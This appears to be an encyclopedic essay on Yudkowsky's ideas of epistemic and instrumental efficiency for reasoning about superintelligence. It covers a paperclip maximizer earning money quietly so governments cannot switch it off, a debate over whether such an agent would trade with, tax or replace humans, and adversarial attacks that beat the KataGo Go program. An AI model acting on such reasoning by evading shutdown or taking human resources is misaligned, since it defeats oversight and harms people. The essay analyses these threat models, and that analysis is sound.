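# Epistemic and instrumental efficiency as a heuristic for reasoning about superintelligence

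## What it means for an agent to be efficient

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI alignment, defined epistemic and instrumental efficiency to help people reason about agents smarter than themselves. An agent is epistemically efficient if an observer cannot predict which way its estimates will err. It is instrumentally efficient if the observer cannot find a strategy that serves the agent's goals better than the one it chooses. The agent is usually a hypothetical superintelligence, a machine that in every cognitive domain either far outperforms every human or performs as well as anything could.

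Both definitions appear on one Arbital page, *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*. Arbital was a website its makers envisioned as a successor to Wikipedia, and Yudkowsky wrote about a quarter of a million words for it, mostly about alignment. The project ended in 2017. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025) describes how the LessWrong team later worked with MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to move the public content to LessWrong, a web forum. The team's February 2025 reading list, *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, includes efficiency among the lesser-known ideas in the collection and gives only a rough date for the Arbital writing, between 2015 and 2017.

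### The two definitions

Let $X$ be some quantity, $a$ the agent's estimate of it, and $I$ everything the observer knows. The agent is epistemically efficient relative to that observer when

$$E[X \mid a, I] = a.$$

After the observer hears the estimate and considers everything they know, their expectation of the true value is exactly that estimate. (Arbital gives the definition in words, and the equation is one way to make it exact.) It matters that the observer has already heard $a$. Suppose an agent reports 80 half the time and 120 the other half, and that the true values average 90 in the first case and 110 in the second. Its errors average to zero, so in one sense it is unbiased. But an observer who knows the pattern will add 10 to every 80 and subtract 10 from every 120, and will be closer to the truth on average, so the agent is not efficient relative to that observer.

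For instrumental efficiency, let $U$ measure how well things go by the agent's own preferences. Let $\pi^*$ be the strategy the agent selects, and $H$ the set of strategies the observer can find using the same options. The agent is instrumentally efficient when

$$E[U \mid \pi^*] \ge E[U \mid \pi] \quad \text{for every } \pi \text{ in } H.$$

$E[U \mid \pi]$ is the expected utility of strategy $\pi$, the average of $U over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Losing a sensible gamble is therefore no evidence that an agent is inefficient. Arbital's *Superintelligent* uses the same comparison to reject claims about what a superintelligence would do.

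Before the agent acts, an observer may calculate that their own plan is better than the one the agent then picks. If the observer believes the agent is efficient, the agent's choice is evidence against that calculation, and the observer has to stop expecting their own plan to do better.

The second definition doesn't require the agent's preferences to be good. The standard hypothetical example is the paperclip maximizer, an agent whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. It could be perfectly efficient at pursuing that goal.

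Both properties are relative to an observer. A program may be efficient relative to a casual chess player and inefficient relative to a grandmaster with hours to study the board. They are also relative to a domain, meaning a class of problems and the options available for solving them. Tic-tac-toe shows why the options matter. If play is limited to the grid, a superintelligence can do no better than play perfectly, which a human can also do. Arbital notes that in a real-world game it badly wanted to win, it might sabotage the other player, and a judgment about its moves on the grid would not cover that. Yudkowsky calls an agent simply "efficient" only when it is efficient in both senses, relative to all of humanity and in every domain. Such an agent would almost surely be a superintelligence.

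### What an efficient agent may still get wrong

Yudkowsky's example is estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence need not know the exact number, since that would take finer measurements than it is likely to have. But it would be odd for a human to predict that its estimate will be 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are so light. The superintelligence also knows how light they are. Any reasoning that leads the human to expect the error is available to the superintelligence too, so it can correct its estimate before answering.

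The mathematics behind this is short. Let $J$ be everything the agent knows, and suppose its estimate is the right expectation given that knowledge, $a = E[X \mid J]$. If $J$ contains all of $I$, then

$$E[X \mid a, I] = E\big[E[X \mid J] \mid a, I\big] = E[a \mid a, I] = a.$$

An agent is epistemically efficient relative to an observer if it knows everything the observer knows and reasons as the observer would want to after learning whatever else the agent knows. This does not limit the size of the agent's errors, which can be enormous when the evidence is thin.

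It also shows that an agent can fail to be efficient simply because the observer has private information. An observer holding a playing card face down knows its suit, and the agent may not, however intelligent it is. If $I$ includes everything the observer knows, almost any agent would be inefficient about facts like this. Arbital's market comparisons avoid this problem by ruling out private information, and claims about superintelligence need the same restriction or a suitable choice of domain.

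Instrumental efficiency also doesn't require a perfect strategy. The agent's strategy has to be at least as good as the best one the observer can find, but there may be far better strategies that neither has thought of. A chess program can be efficient relative to a beginner and still lose every game to a stronger program.

The definitions include two requirements that are easy to overlook. Epistemic efficiency requires that the agent can always learn a model of the world that predicts at least as accurately as any model used by humans or human institutions. If humans could sometimes consider a true hypothesis that the agent could not, they would sometimes predict better. Instrumental efficiency requires that the agent can think of any useful strategy that humans can, because skill at comparing plans doesn't help with a plan the agent never considers. One reader of the page inferred that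 the film robot that cannot understand love or self-sacrifice is not epistemically efficient. If humans can predict what people will do out of love, an efficient agent must predict it at least as well.

### What the idea borrows from markets

Yudkowsky's main analogy for epistemic efficiency is the efficient market hypothesis. In Eugene Fama's classic 1970 statement of the hypothesis, prices in an efficient market fully reflect the available information. Fama also distinguished versions of it by the information that prices reflect: past prices alone, all public information, or private information as well. In such a market, nobody can use that information to reliably predict excess returns, meaning returns beyond the normal reward for holding a risky asset. If traders could see that a share was going to jump next week, they would compete to buy it now, raising its price until the opportunity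 was gone.

Yudkowsky concludes from this that we should doubt people who say they can beat the estimate. If an uncle boasts that he made a lot of money by predicting that General Motors shares would rise, an experienced believer in efficient markets puts it down to luck. If someone's theory of the economy implies that large companies' shares make 10% moves that anyone can foresee a month ahead, the believer concludes that the theory is wrong. If someone earns a steady income selling options by a simple method, the believer suspects that the method will one day lose all the gains. Arbital recommends at least this much doubt towards a human who proposes to improve on an efficient agent's estimates.

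The analogy holds even when prices turn out to be wrong. Suppose a drug company's shares trade at $100 before the result of a trial, after which they will rise to $150 with probability one third or fall to $75 with probability two thirds. The price is certain to be wrong by a wide margin, and an outsider can correctly predict that it will probably fall. But the probability-weighted average of the two outcomes is $100, so betting either way has no expected profit. In the definition of epistemic efficiency, the "direction" of an error therefore has to mean the direction of the expected error.

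The analogy with markets is imperfect because prices become efficient when many competing traders profit from correcting each other's mistakes, and a single machine estimating the mass of a star has no such competitors. Evidence that markets are efficient shows that efficiency is possible, but not that intelligence alone would produce it.

### Why strategies need a different comparison

Markets help even less with instrumental efficiency, because a price estimates the value of something and does not choose what to do. In Yudkowsky's example, nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on guaranteeing liquidity and get a well-traded market to design a liquid fluoride thorium plant at least as good as any design an onlooker had proposed beforehand. A firm could compare courses of action by running markets on its own share price conditional on different decisions, but somebody would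 still have to think of those courses of action first.

Yudkowsky's example is a modern chess program, which an ordinary player should treat as instrumentally efficient relative to themselves. If the program makes a move that looks bad, the player should conclude that it is about to do very well, or that the move they expected was worse than it seemed. The only explanation of a move that the player should trust is that it gave the best chance of winning. An explanation such as "it likes to move its pawn" would imply that the player can see a mistaken habit that makes the program lose games. Yudkowsky knows of no agent that is instrumentally efficient relative to humans in general in the real world.

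A companion page, Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents*, extends this idea by describing the paperclip maximizer as a time machine connected to an output channel, with no mind or intentions. The machine looks ahead to see how many paperclips would result from each possible output, and always gives the output that leads to the most. The metaphor helps readers avoid imagining the agent as a villain with habits and moods. But it describes something stronger than the definition requires, since the machine finds the best possible output, while an efficient agent only has to do as well as the best output the observer can find.

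### Efficient, superhuman and optimal

Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* distinguishes "efficient" from "superhuman" on a scale of ability relative to humans. Most of its examples come from board games.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can do nothing its human operators cannot do | Computer chess in 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | Clearly weaker, with some surprising moves | Computer chess in 1986, against a master |
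| Par-human | Wins some, loses some | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | As good as exceptionally competent humans | Computer chess just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Computer chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice adds nothing to its performance | Computer chess around 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Far beyond humans in margin, or in ways that shock experts | Speed of computer arithmetic; Go in 2017 |
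| Optimal | Nothing could do better | Computer checkers in 2007 |

An agent can be efficient without being superhuman, and vice versa. Humans learn optimal play in tic-tac-toe after a little practice, so an optimal program is efficient there but not superhuman. In a rich domain, a program might play in a way that astonishes masters and still have odd weaknesses that lead it to make an occasional move those masters can see is wrong. It would then be strongly superhuman but not efficient. Being superhuman depends on overall results, which can be strong despite many visible blunders, whereas an efficient agent makes no kind of blunder that the observer could have predicted.

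The chess entry for 2016 is less certain than the table suggests. It is based on an impression that teams of a human and a program were starting to lose to programs playing alone, with a request beside it for readers to supply a citation. The page that defines efficiency more cautiously says that a human may sometimes still have found a better move than the program.

### Why corporations do not qualify

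People sometimes describe corporations as superintelligences that already exist, often to suggest that they are the real danger. Yudkowsky uses efficiency to argue against the label, and corporations are a useful case because they are plainly superhuman at some things. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* grants that Boeing can design a far better airliner than any single Boeing engineer could. Designing an airliner divides well among thousands of people, but some other work does not. If a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it could have chosen its best player but probably would not have played much above that player's level. When Garry Kasparov played chess against "the World", a large crowd choosing its moves together, he won.

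A company can be instrumentally inefficient even when its share price is efficient. Outsiders can often see a better way for a company to pursue its own ends, such as future profits, than the way it has chosen. Its share price commonly jumps when it fires its chief executive or drops a policy that many investors had thought foolish for years. The shares may have been priced correctly all along, at the value of a company making a mistake that small shareholders had no power to stop. Yudkowsky's argument needs a small qualification, because someone who buys enough of the company can correct the mistake and profit. But control is expensive, and a mistake that costs less than control does can last a long time.

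Yudkowsky also argues that economic theory does not imply that corporations are instrumentally efficient. If it did, anyone could get the best reactor design that humans can imagine by writing a contract that made a company's profits depend on delivering it, and nobody believes that contracts work that well.

Very few companies run internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time. Arbital suggests that the results would often embarrass overconfident managers, but that the few companies with busy, well-subsidized markets may be epistemically efficient on the questions those markets cover. For strategy, there is no known method of pooling many people's judgment into plans that no individual contributor could improve. People inside a company also have their own interests, so an executive may turn down a profitable course for fear of personal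 legal liability.

Yudkowsky presents all this as common knowledge about business and gives no figures. That probably suffices for the conclusion, because a few clear and lasting mistakes are enough to show that a company is not efficient. How much the conclusion matters for arguments about AI risk is a separate dispute.

### The self-correction argument

None of this gives a reason to expect that a superintelligence would be efficient. A reader posted one under the Arbital page. Spelled out step by step, it runs:

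1. An AI will not knowingly be biased, because if it knew of a bias it would correct it.
2. Predicting the errors left in one's own predictions is a task, and superintelligences are by definition better at it than humans.
3. Suppose that a superintelligence makes some error that humans can predict.
4. By 2, the superintelligence can predict that error too.
5. By 1, it would already have corrected the error, which contradicts 3.
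6. So superintelligences are efficient at all tasks.

The reader concludes the opposite in the last line, that a superintelligence "cannot be efficient at any task". This is plainly a slip for "inefficient", since the reader states the intended conclusion just before the proof.

The main problem is the inference from 2 to 4. Suppose a first draft of some forecasts contains 100 errors, of which the superintelligence finds 95 and the best human critics find 60. The superintelligence is much better at the task, but if three of the five errors it missed are among the 60, humans can predict three errors in its corrected forecasts. To rule this out, premise 2 would have to state that the superintelligence finds every error that any human finds, which is efficiency in the domain of finding errors. This doesn't follow from the definition of superintelligence either, if a strongly superhuman agent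 can still have weaknesses that humans can see. The argument therefore partly assumes what it sets out to prove. It still has some value as a reduction, because efficiency in finding errors, together with premise 1, implies epistemic efficiency in every other domain.

Premise 1 is close to trivial for an ideal reasoner, because an estimate it knows to be 10% too high is not its best estimate. People and artificial systems do not always correct the errors they know about. Many people, for example, know that they underestimate how long a job will take and keep doing so.

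Even if we grant both premises, the argument doesn't establish instrumental efficiency. An agent might judge every plan it considers without bias and still never consider the plan a human would have suggested.

Yudkowsky's reasoning about the star is stronger because it depends on whether the agent can follow every line of thought that a human can, not on who finds more errors. An agent that follows every such line and gives each the weight it deserves will not miss the three errors. This is a demanding condition, since the agent must actually think of what the human thought of and recognize that it is right.

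## Testing a claim about what a superintelligence would believe or do

People often claim that a superintelligence will do a particular thing to achieve some goal. If we assume it is efficient, we can test the claim without knowing how the superintelligence works. We look for another action that would achieve the same goal better.

### The steps for a claim about an action

Suppose somebody claims that a new paperclip maximizer will announce itself to the world's governments and demand factories. The test goes as follows.

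1. Restate the claim as "the agent will do X because X serves goal G". Here X is announcing itself and demanding factories, and G is having as many paperclips as possible.
2. Fix G, the agent's options and its constraints. Can it earn money without anyone noticing? Can governments still switch it off?
3. Look for a strategy Y, among those options, that serves G better than X. If governments can still switch it off, it might do better to earn money quietly and order the factories through ordinary companies.
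4. If there is such a Y, conclude that the agent will not do X, or that Y is worse than it looks, or that X is better than it looks.
5. Do not conclude that the agent will do Y. It may find something better still.

In conversation, Arbital recommends saying only that a paperclip maximizer wouldn't do X because Y would produce more paperclips. Reciting the two exceptions every time invites people to keep defending X even when they had no particular reason to pick it. The shorter answer is reasonable when Y is plainly better, since it depends only on the agent noticing what a human can see in five minutes, but the exceptions matter when the comparison is close.

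Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, to illustrate the reason for the warning against predicting Y. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play just as well by making those moves. Its programmers could not predict each move, but they knew it would try to win and could be more confident about the result than about the next move. We can likewise rule out some strategies for a superintelligence without knowing which one it will choose.

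One easy way to misuse the procedure is to give the agent one's own goal when fixing G. For example, someone might argue that a superintelligence would never fill the planet with paperclips, because anything so intelligent would see that a world with music and friendship is better. The speaker prefers that world, but it contains far fewer paperclips, so creating it is not a better strategy for an agent whose goal is to make paperclips.

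People can also easily forget the agent's constraints. A novice playing a strong chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but does know, as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out, that it won't reach out and upset the board. The claim that the program would knock the pieces over to avoid losing is wrong because the program has no such option. The opposite mistake is to treat a constraint as permanent when the agent could remove it.

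People sometimes say only that a superintelligence "would think of that". Suppose engineers propose a safeguard and a critic replies that a superintelligence would think of a way round it. If the critic can describe a way round, this is a strong reply, because an efficient agent does at least as well as any strategy the critic can find. But efficiency doesn't imply that a way round exists, so a critic who can't describe one has to give other reasons to distrust the safeguard, and there may be good ones.

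People can also use the phrase "it would have thought of that" to defend a bad prediction. Someone predicts that a superintelligence will follow a certain plan, and gives this answer when a listener points out a flaw. But efficiency is a reason to trust strategies that the agent selects, so it doesn't support a plan that so far only a person has chosen.

### The steps for a claim about a mistaken belief

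Suppose the claim is that a superintelligence trained on news reports will overestimate deaths in plane crashes, because newspapers cover crashes so heavily.

1. Restate the claim as "the agent's estimate will be too high (or too low) because of R". Here R is the heavy coverage.
2. Fix the quantity and the information available to the agent.
3. Ask whether the agent can know R and reason from it as the observer does.
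4. If it can, conclude that it will not make this error, or that R is a weaker reason than it looks, or that the agent has other evidence that outweighs R.
5. Do not conclude that its estimate will be exact, or that it will match the observer's own corrected figure.

Most people know that newspapers report plane crashes more than car crashes, so the agent can make the same correction as the observer. The claim would be harder to dismiss if the observer knew of a crash that nobody had reported. The test applies only to what the agent believes, because an agent with an accurate estimate may tell people something else if that serves its goals.

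### What to conclude from a surprising choice

The fourth step allows three conclusions. If the agent does X after all, one of the two exceptions may apply, or the agent may have made a mistake, since we are rarely certain that an agent is efficient. A mistake is more likely if the agent often overlooks better strategies.

Here is an example with invented numbers. An observer is 90% sure that Y beats X, and then the agent picks X. Suppose it picks X 80% of the time when the observer is wrong. (It doesn't pick X every time, because it may prefer some third strategy.) Let $q$ be how often it picks X when the observer is right. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the observer was right is now

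$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agent picks X}) = \frac{0.9\,q}{0.9\,q + 0.1 \times 0.8}.$$

| How often the agent picks X when Y is better | Chance of X before the agent chooses | Chance that the observer was right, after seeing X |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 5% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 36% |
| 30% | 35% | 77% |

If the agent's oversight rate is 0.5%, the observer should give up a belief they held with 90% confidence. If the rate is 30%, they should mostly keep the belief and conclude that the agent has probably blundered. The rate also affects how confidently they can predict beforehand that the agent won't do X. The rate for a given agent has to be estimated from evidence.

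An observer who decides they were wrong may have overrated Y or underrated X. *Vingean uncertainty* gives a reason to favor the second explanation when X was very unexpected. Imagine a player called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities that an observer assigns to Deep Blue's moves. The observer has the same expectations about both players' next moves. But when RandomBlue makes an unlikely move, the observer should expect to beat it sooner, and when Deep Blue makes one, they should expect a harder game. Deep Blue chose its move because it rated that move above every alternative. A hidden flaw in the observer's favorite move would explain why Deep Blue rejected that move, but not why it chose the surprising one over all the others.

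### Why one cannot talk a time machine round

Comparing strategies by the agent's goal is harder when we picture the agent as a person, because we may then imagine reasoning with it. We might argue that humans are very productive, so it would surely get more paperclips by trading with them than by turning them into paperclips. Yudkowsky's time-machine metaphor corrects this, because it makes little sense to plead with a device that gives whichever output leads to the most paperclips. Arbital suggests asking instead which universe ends up with more paperclips. Our argument doesn't affect the outcome, since the machine will trade only if trade leads to the most paperclips.

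People can still affect what the machine does by changing the consequences. If humans would destroy a factory in response to an attack, attacking them leads to fewer paperclips than it otherwise would. The comparison should include such threats and promises if humans would carry them out.

The time machine metaphor helps us compare a superintelligence's options once we know what they are, but it doesn't show what a superintelligence is able to do. The time machine can find a 4096-bit encryption key instantly, because it selects the output that unlocks the message. A real superintelligence would have to calculate the key or get it some other way, and it might fail. A claim that it could break a certain code therefore needs an argument about computing or security.

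### Would a superintelligence keep humans alive in order to trade with them?

Consider the claim that a superintelligence would leave humans alive and trade with them. Suppose its goal, such as making paperclips, gives no weight to human welfare. We then ask whether it could achieve that goal better by taking the resources that humans use. The answer depends heavily on which options and constraints we assume.

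Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) starts with a simpler claim, popular among people who want AI to develop faster, that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers only about 0.0000000454% of the sky. A superintelligence might enclose the Sun in a Dyson shell, a hypothetical structure that captures all of a star's light. Leaving a hole for Earth would mean giving up that fraction of the light. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, and he will not send you that amount merely because he has plenty left.

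Some commenters objected that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity. But he gave it to causes he chose, and Yudkowsky argues that the size of a fortune doesn't matter unless its owner wants to make the purchase. A superintelligence that cared even a little about humans would have a different G, and we would have to repeat the test.

Yudkowsky also assumes that the agent can always use more energy. An agent that needed only a few gigawatts would lose nothing by leaving the hole, so taking all the sunlight would not be a better strategy. He replies that AI companies would regard such an unambitious system as a failure and build another. One commenter was less sure that capable systems must be so relentless, and gave the example of HexHex, a program for the board game Hex trained only to maximize its chance of winning. Once victory is certain, a slack move does not lower that chance.

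Yudkowsky compares the idea of humans paying for the sunlight to getting $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo cookie. Arnault would have to value the cookie at more than $77 and also be unable to get one for less elsewhere.

People who expect trade often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

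| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

Under the trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Freedonia is faster at making both, but in the time it takes to make one hot dog it could make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Trading two buns for each hot dog therefore saves both countries time.

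The arithmetic assumes that the workers in both countries continue to exist. Yudkowsky points out that comparative advantage did not keep horses from the glue factory after cars arrived, because a horse's work may be worth less than its hay. The LessWrong post *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that the principle compares trade with being left alone, so both parties must be free to refuse, and horses never were. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, having the Portuguese make wine might still be efficient, but whether they benefited would depend on the dictator.

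*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives another example, in which a human needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, and an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the human trades one video for two of the AI's hamburgers, the human saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But if the AI could take the 10,000 joules the human would have spent on the video, it would gain a thousand times what it gains from the trade. Trade is better for the AI only if taking the energy used more than 9,990 joules.

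### Thompson's case for restraint

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson reaches a more hopeful conclusion. His superintelligence also gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc, which humans own, to make paperclips, and it will steal the zinc if stealing benefits it. He then weakens the humans' position case by case.

- **Humans can punish theft.** The superintelligence trades if the punishment would leave it worse off than trading and if humans would rather pay for the punishment than put up with the theft.
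- **Humans cannot punish it but can move to a rival superintelligence.** It takes only part of their zinc, provided it cares enough about future income.
- **Humans cannot leave.** It taxes them like a self-interested autocrat, again provided it is patient, because people who lose everything produce less afterwards.
- **It has only one chance to take anything.** Humans produce just enough to live on, so there is little to steal. A sufficiently patient superintelligence pays them in advance to produce more, and an impatient one ignores them.

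When humans can flee, or when they are trapped, the condition for restraint is

$$\delta(S - s) \ge S - T.$$

$S$ is what the superintelligence gains by taking everything now, $T$ is what it gains in each period by taking only part, and $s$ is what it gains in each later period after taking everything. The discount factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit received next period, so a higher $\delta$ means more patience. With the invented values $S = 100$, $T = 40$ and $s = 10$, the superintelligence takes only part when $\delta$ is at least two thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He concludes that the worst outcome requires punishment, escape and patience all to fail at once.

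The 2025 post *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* on the economics blog Marginal Revolution welcomed an earlier version as a contribution to a literature rather than the final word. The model is useful here because Thompson states his conditions precisely enough to see which ones Yudkowsky would reject.

### Where Yudkowsky and Thompson disagree

They agree that a superintelligence would be competent. Thompson's superintelligence chooses the most efficient means to its goal and foresees how humans will respond. It doesn't trade even in the two cases the inequality governs, because taking part of the zinc without paying is better for it. Humans survive in those cases as a source of income, which Thompson acknowledges could amount to slavery.

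The disagreement is about the agent's options. Thompson's superintelligence can trade with humans or take what they produce, but in the model it can't replace them with machines and use their land and energy itself. Suppose we add that option to the invented numbers. Replacing humans costs 200 in the first period and yields 60 in every later period, compared with 40 per period from taxing them. Replacement is then better whenever $\delta$ is above about 0.92. A very patient superintelligence would get rid of the humans because the higher later income would outweigh the initial cost. So patience protects humans only if they remain worth more to the superintelligence than whatever could replace them.

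Thompson argues in a footnote that a superintelligence would have better uses for its processing power than mining zinc, such as interstellar engineering, and could leave the mining to humans. This would be persuasive if processing power stayed scarce. But a superintelligence that can build more machines could mine zinc without taking any processing power away from engineering, a possibility that a commenter on the post about horses raised. The same commenter compared hiring humans to letting a toddler cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. The supervision, delay and spoiled food may outweigh the value of the toddler's help.

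They also assume different constraints. Thompson's more favorable cases need either a government that can punish the superintelligence or a rival to which humans can flee. Yudkowsky's argument concerns superintelligences that don't care about humans and can take the sunlight. One critic replied under his post that even a small downside to killing humans would deter a superintelligence if the benefit were smaller still, and that the downsides could include resistance and losing the trust of other AIs. The critic observed that the United States could easily occupy Costa Rica but has no good reason to. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that advanced nanotechnology would remove almost all of the downside.

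A difference in power doesn't by itself rule out trade. In the discussion of *Comparative Advantage and AI*, another LessWrong post, one participant argued that humans would gladly supply mosquitoes with stored blood if the mosquitoes agreed to stop biting. We don't make this trade because mosquitoes can't make agreements. Another participant replied that humanity uses far more resources than a superintelligence would need to kill everyone, and that the superintelligence would spend those resources once and keep humanity's indefinitely. This is a good answer if killing everyone takes few resources and humans produce little that the superintelligence wants, but both points are in dispute.

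Comparative advantage therefore doesn't settle whether humans would survive, and neither does Yudkowsky's $77 figure, which measures what a superintelligence would gain from Earth's sunlight but not what it would lose by taking it. Sparing humans could also have benefits that neither calculation includes. Some commenters suggested that a superintelligence might keep its creators alive to show others it may later meet that it can be trusted. That is speculative, but if a superintelligence did leave Earth its sunlight, this would be a more plausible explanation than a failure to notice the sunlight.

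## Checking whether an agent is efficient in a given domain

We assume efficiency when we reason about a hypothetical superintelligence, but we can check it in a real system. If an observer can't predict which way an agent's estimates will err, no correction the observer states in advance should make those estimates more accurate. So we state a correction, apply it to the agent's estimates in new cases, and see whether they become more accurate.

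### A test for predictable bias

Suppose a forecaster says 70% on each of 200 independent questions, and 85% of the events happen. If 70% were the right probability each time, the share of events that happen would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200}} \approx 0.032.$$

The gap of 15 points is about 4.6 standard errors, far too large to put down to chance.

To see what a correction is worth, count each outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and average the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes. If a fraction $f$ of the events happen and the forecaster always says $p$, this mean squared error is

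$$f(1-f) + (p-f)^2.$$

With $f = 0.85$, a forecast of 70% has an expected squared error of 0.15, and a forecast of 85% has an expected squared error of 0.1275. The correction lowers the error by 0.0225, which is the square of the gap between 0.70 and 0.85.

This doesn't yet show that the forecaster is inefficient, because the observer chose 85% after seeing the answers, and almost any record can be improved that way. The observer has to fit the correction on the first 200 questions and test it on later ones. If 80% of the later events happen, the correction still helps, but the gain falls to 0.0075. If fewer than 77.5% happen, the corrected forecasts are worse than the originals.

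The questions also have to be independent. If the 200 questions fell into 20 groups of ten, and all ten in a group always came out the same way, there would be only 20 independent results, and the same gap would be about 1.5 standard errors. An observer who tries many corrections will find some that worked by luck, which is another reason to test corrections on new cases.

If a forecaster never learns how its old forecasts turned out, it lacks the record the observer uses. It is inefficient relative to that observer, but this is weak evidence of how well it reasons. The test would be fairer if the forecaster saw the record before the second round.

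Passing the test is weaker evidence of efficiency than failing it is of inefficiency. On 200 questions, a bias of five percentage points would be only about 1.5 standard errors, so the observer could easily miss it. There may also be corrections that nobody has tried.

To test an agent's strategies, an observer names in advance an action they think is better than the agent's. Someone then tries both actions and compares how well each achieves the agent's own goal. This is practical in chess, where two programs can play hundreds of games from the same position. A company's decision to build a factory happens only once, so judging whether another choice would have been better requires a model of what would have happened.

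### Mistakes and misread goals

Suppose a group of shares returns 12% a year, and an economist's model gives 8% as the normal return for shares that risky. The extra 4% may mean that investors priced the shares too low, or that the model underestimates their risk. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem, and Fama made it central to the study of efficient markets. A test of whether prices are efficient is always also a test of some model of normal returns, so a failed test doesn't show whether the prices are inefficient or the model is wrong.

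Testing an agent's strategy is difficult for the same reason, except that the test must assume a goal for the agent instead of a normal return. When a chess coach leaves a queen undefended in a game against a child, the move is a blunder if the coach is trying to win, but it may be the best move if the coach is trying to keep the child interested in chess.

In a 2018 paper on inferring the preferences of irrational agents, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann split an agent into a reward function $R$, which represents what it wants, and a planner $p$, which turns that reward into behavior $p(R)$. They showed that observing the behavior doesn't reveal how to make the split. The same behavior could come from a perfect planner pursuing $R$, from a planner that has the reward $-R$ and always makes the worst possible choice according to that reward, or from an agent that wants nothing and follows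 a fixed list of responses.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work, because absurd explanations like these are among the simplest available. An observer needs some further assumption about what the agent wants or how it tends to go wrong.

People constantly make such assumptions about each other and often get them right, so testing can still work despite this result. But the result means tests are most convincing when we know the goal from something other than the behavior being tested. Games are good for this because the rules define winning. Forecasting contests are too, because a forecaster who wants the lowest expected squared error does best by reporting the probability it believes.

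### Share prices

In finance, researchers have tested many proposed corrections to market prices on later data. In 2016 David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 characteristics that academic studies had found to predict share returns. Portfolios based on them earned 26% less in the years after each study's data ended, and 58% less after publication. The 26% drop is an upper limit on how much of the original return was due to luck. McLean and Pontiff attributed the further decline mainly to investors who read the research and traded on it, which is how opportunities should disappear under the efficient market hypothesis. But on average some of the return remained, at least before trading costs.

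In 2020, Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu tried more powerful methods, fitting machine-learning models to earlier decades of US share returns and testing them on later ones. Their best neural network explained about 0.4% of the variation in individual shares' monthly returns. If a share's monthly return has a standard deviation of 10%, the part such a model predicts has a standard deviation of only about 0.6%.

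So stock prices are somewhat predictable, though the joint hypothesis problem means that part of this predictability may be a reward for risk. It is far too small to support a claim to foresee 10% moves a month ahead, which is the claim Yudkowsky uses his analogy to cast doubt on. In arguments about efficiency, how large the predictable errors are often matters more than whether any exist.

### Chess and Go

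In chess, the natural test is whether a human can improve an engine's play. In 2005, humans clearly could. Two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online "freestyle" tournament, in which players could consult any program, against a field that included grandmasters with their own engines.

Correspondence chess is the closest thing to an ongoing version of that experiment. Its international federation allows engines, and players have days for each move. Nearly all games in recent world championship finals were draws. This suggests that human skill now adds very little, but the draws aren't conclusive because both sides have a human and an engine. If perfect play leads to a draw, a human could also improve some of the engine's moves without changing any results. A better experiment would match a human with an engine against the same engine alone, with equal hardware and time.

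The evidence therefore doesn't fully settle whether chess engines had reached efficiency by about 2016, a point on which Arbital's pages differ. Their results are certainly close to efficient, but their numerical evaluations can overrate extra material in a fortress, a blocked position that the stronger side can't break into. Strong players know this, so they can predict that the evaluation is too high, even if the engine has no better move to play.

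The Go program KataGo is the clearest case of a superhuman player that is inefficient. It far outplays the best humans under normal conditions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

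The adversarial program won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group and then surrounding the ring, rather than by playing Go well. KataGo seemed not to detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the trick and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a bot based on KataGo.

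In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses: training KataGo on positions that contained the trap, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing its neural network with one of a different design. They reported that some of these stopped the original attack, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring.

Before the attack, a human watching KataGo beat professionals would have had little reason to expect such a mistake. The weakness appears in positions that sensible opponents rarely create, so millions of ordinary games were weak evidence that it wasn't there. Having someone search for ways to make the agent fail is a much better test, especially if the agent will face opponents.

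### Language models as forecasters

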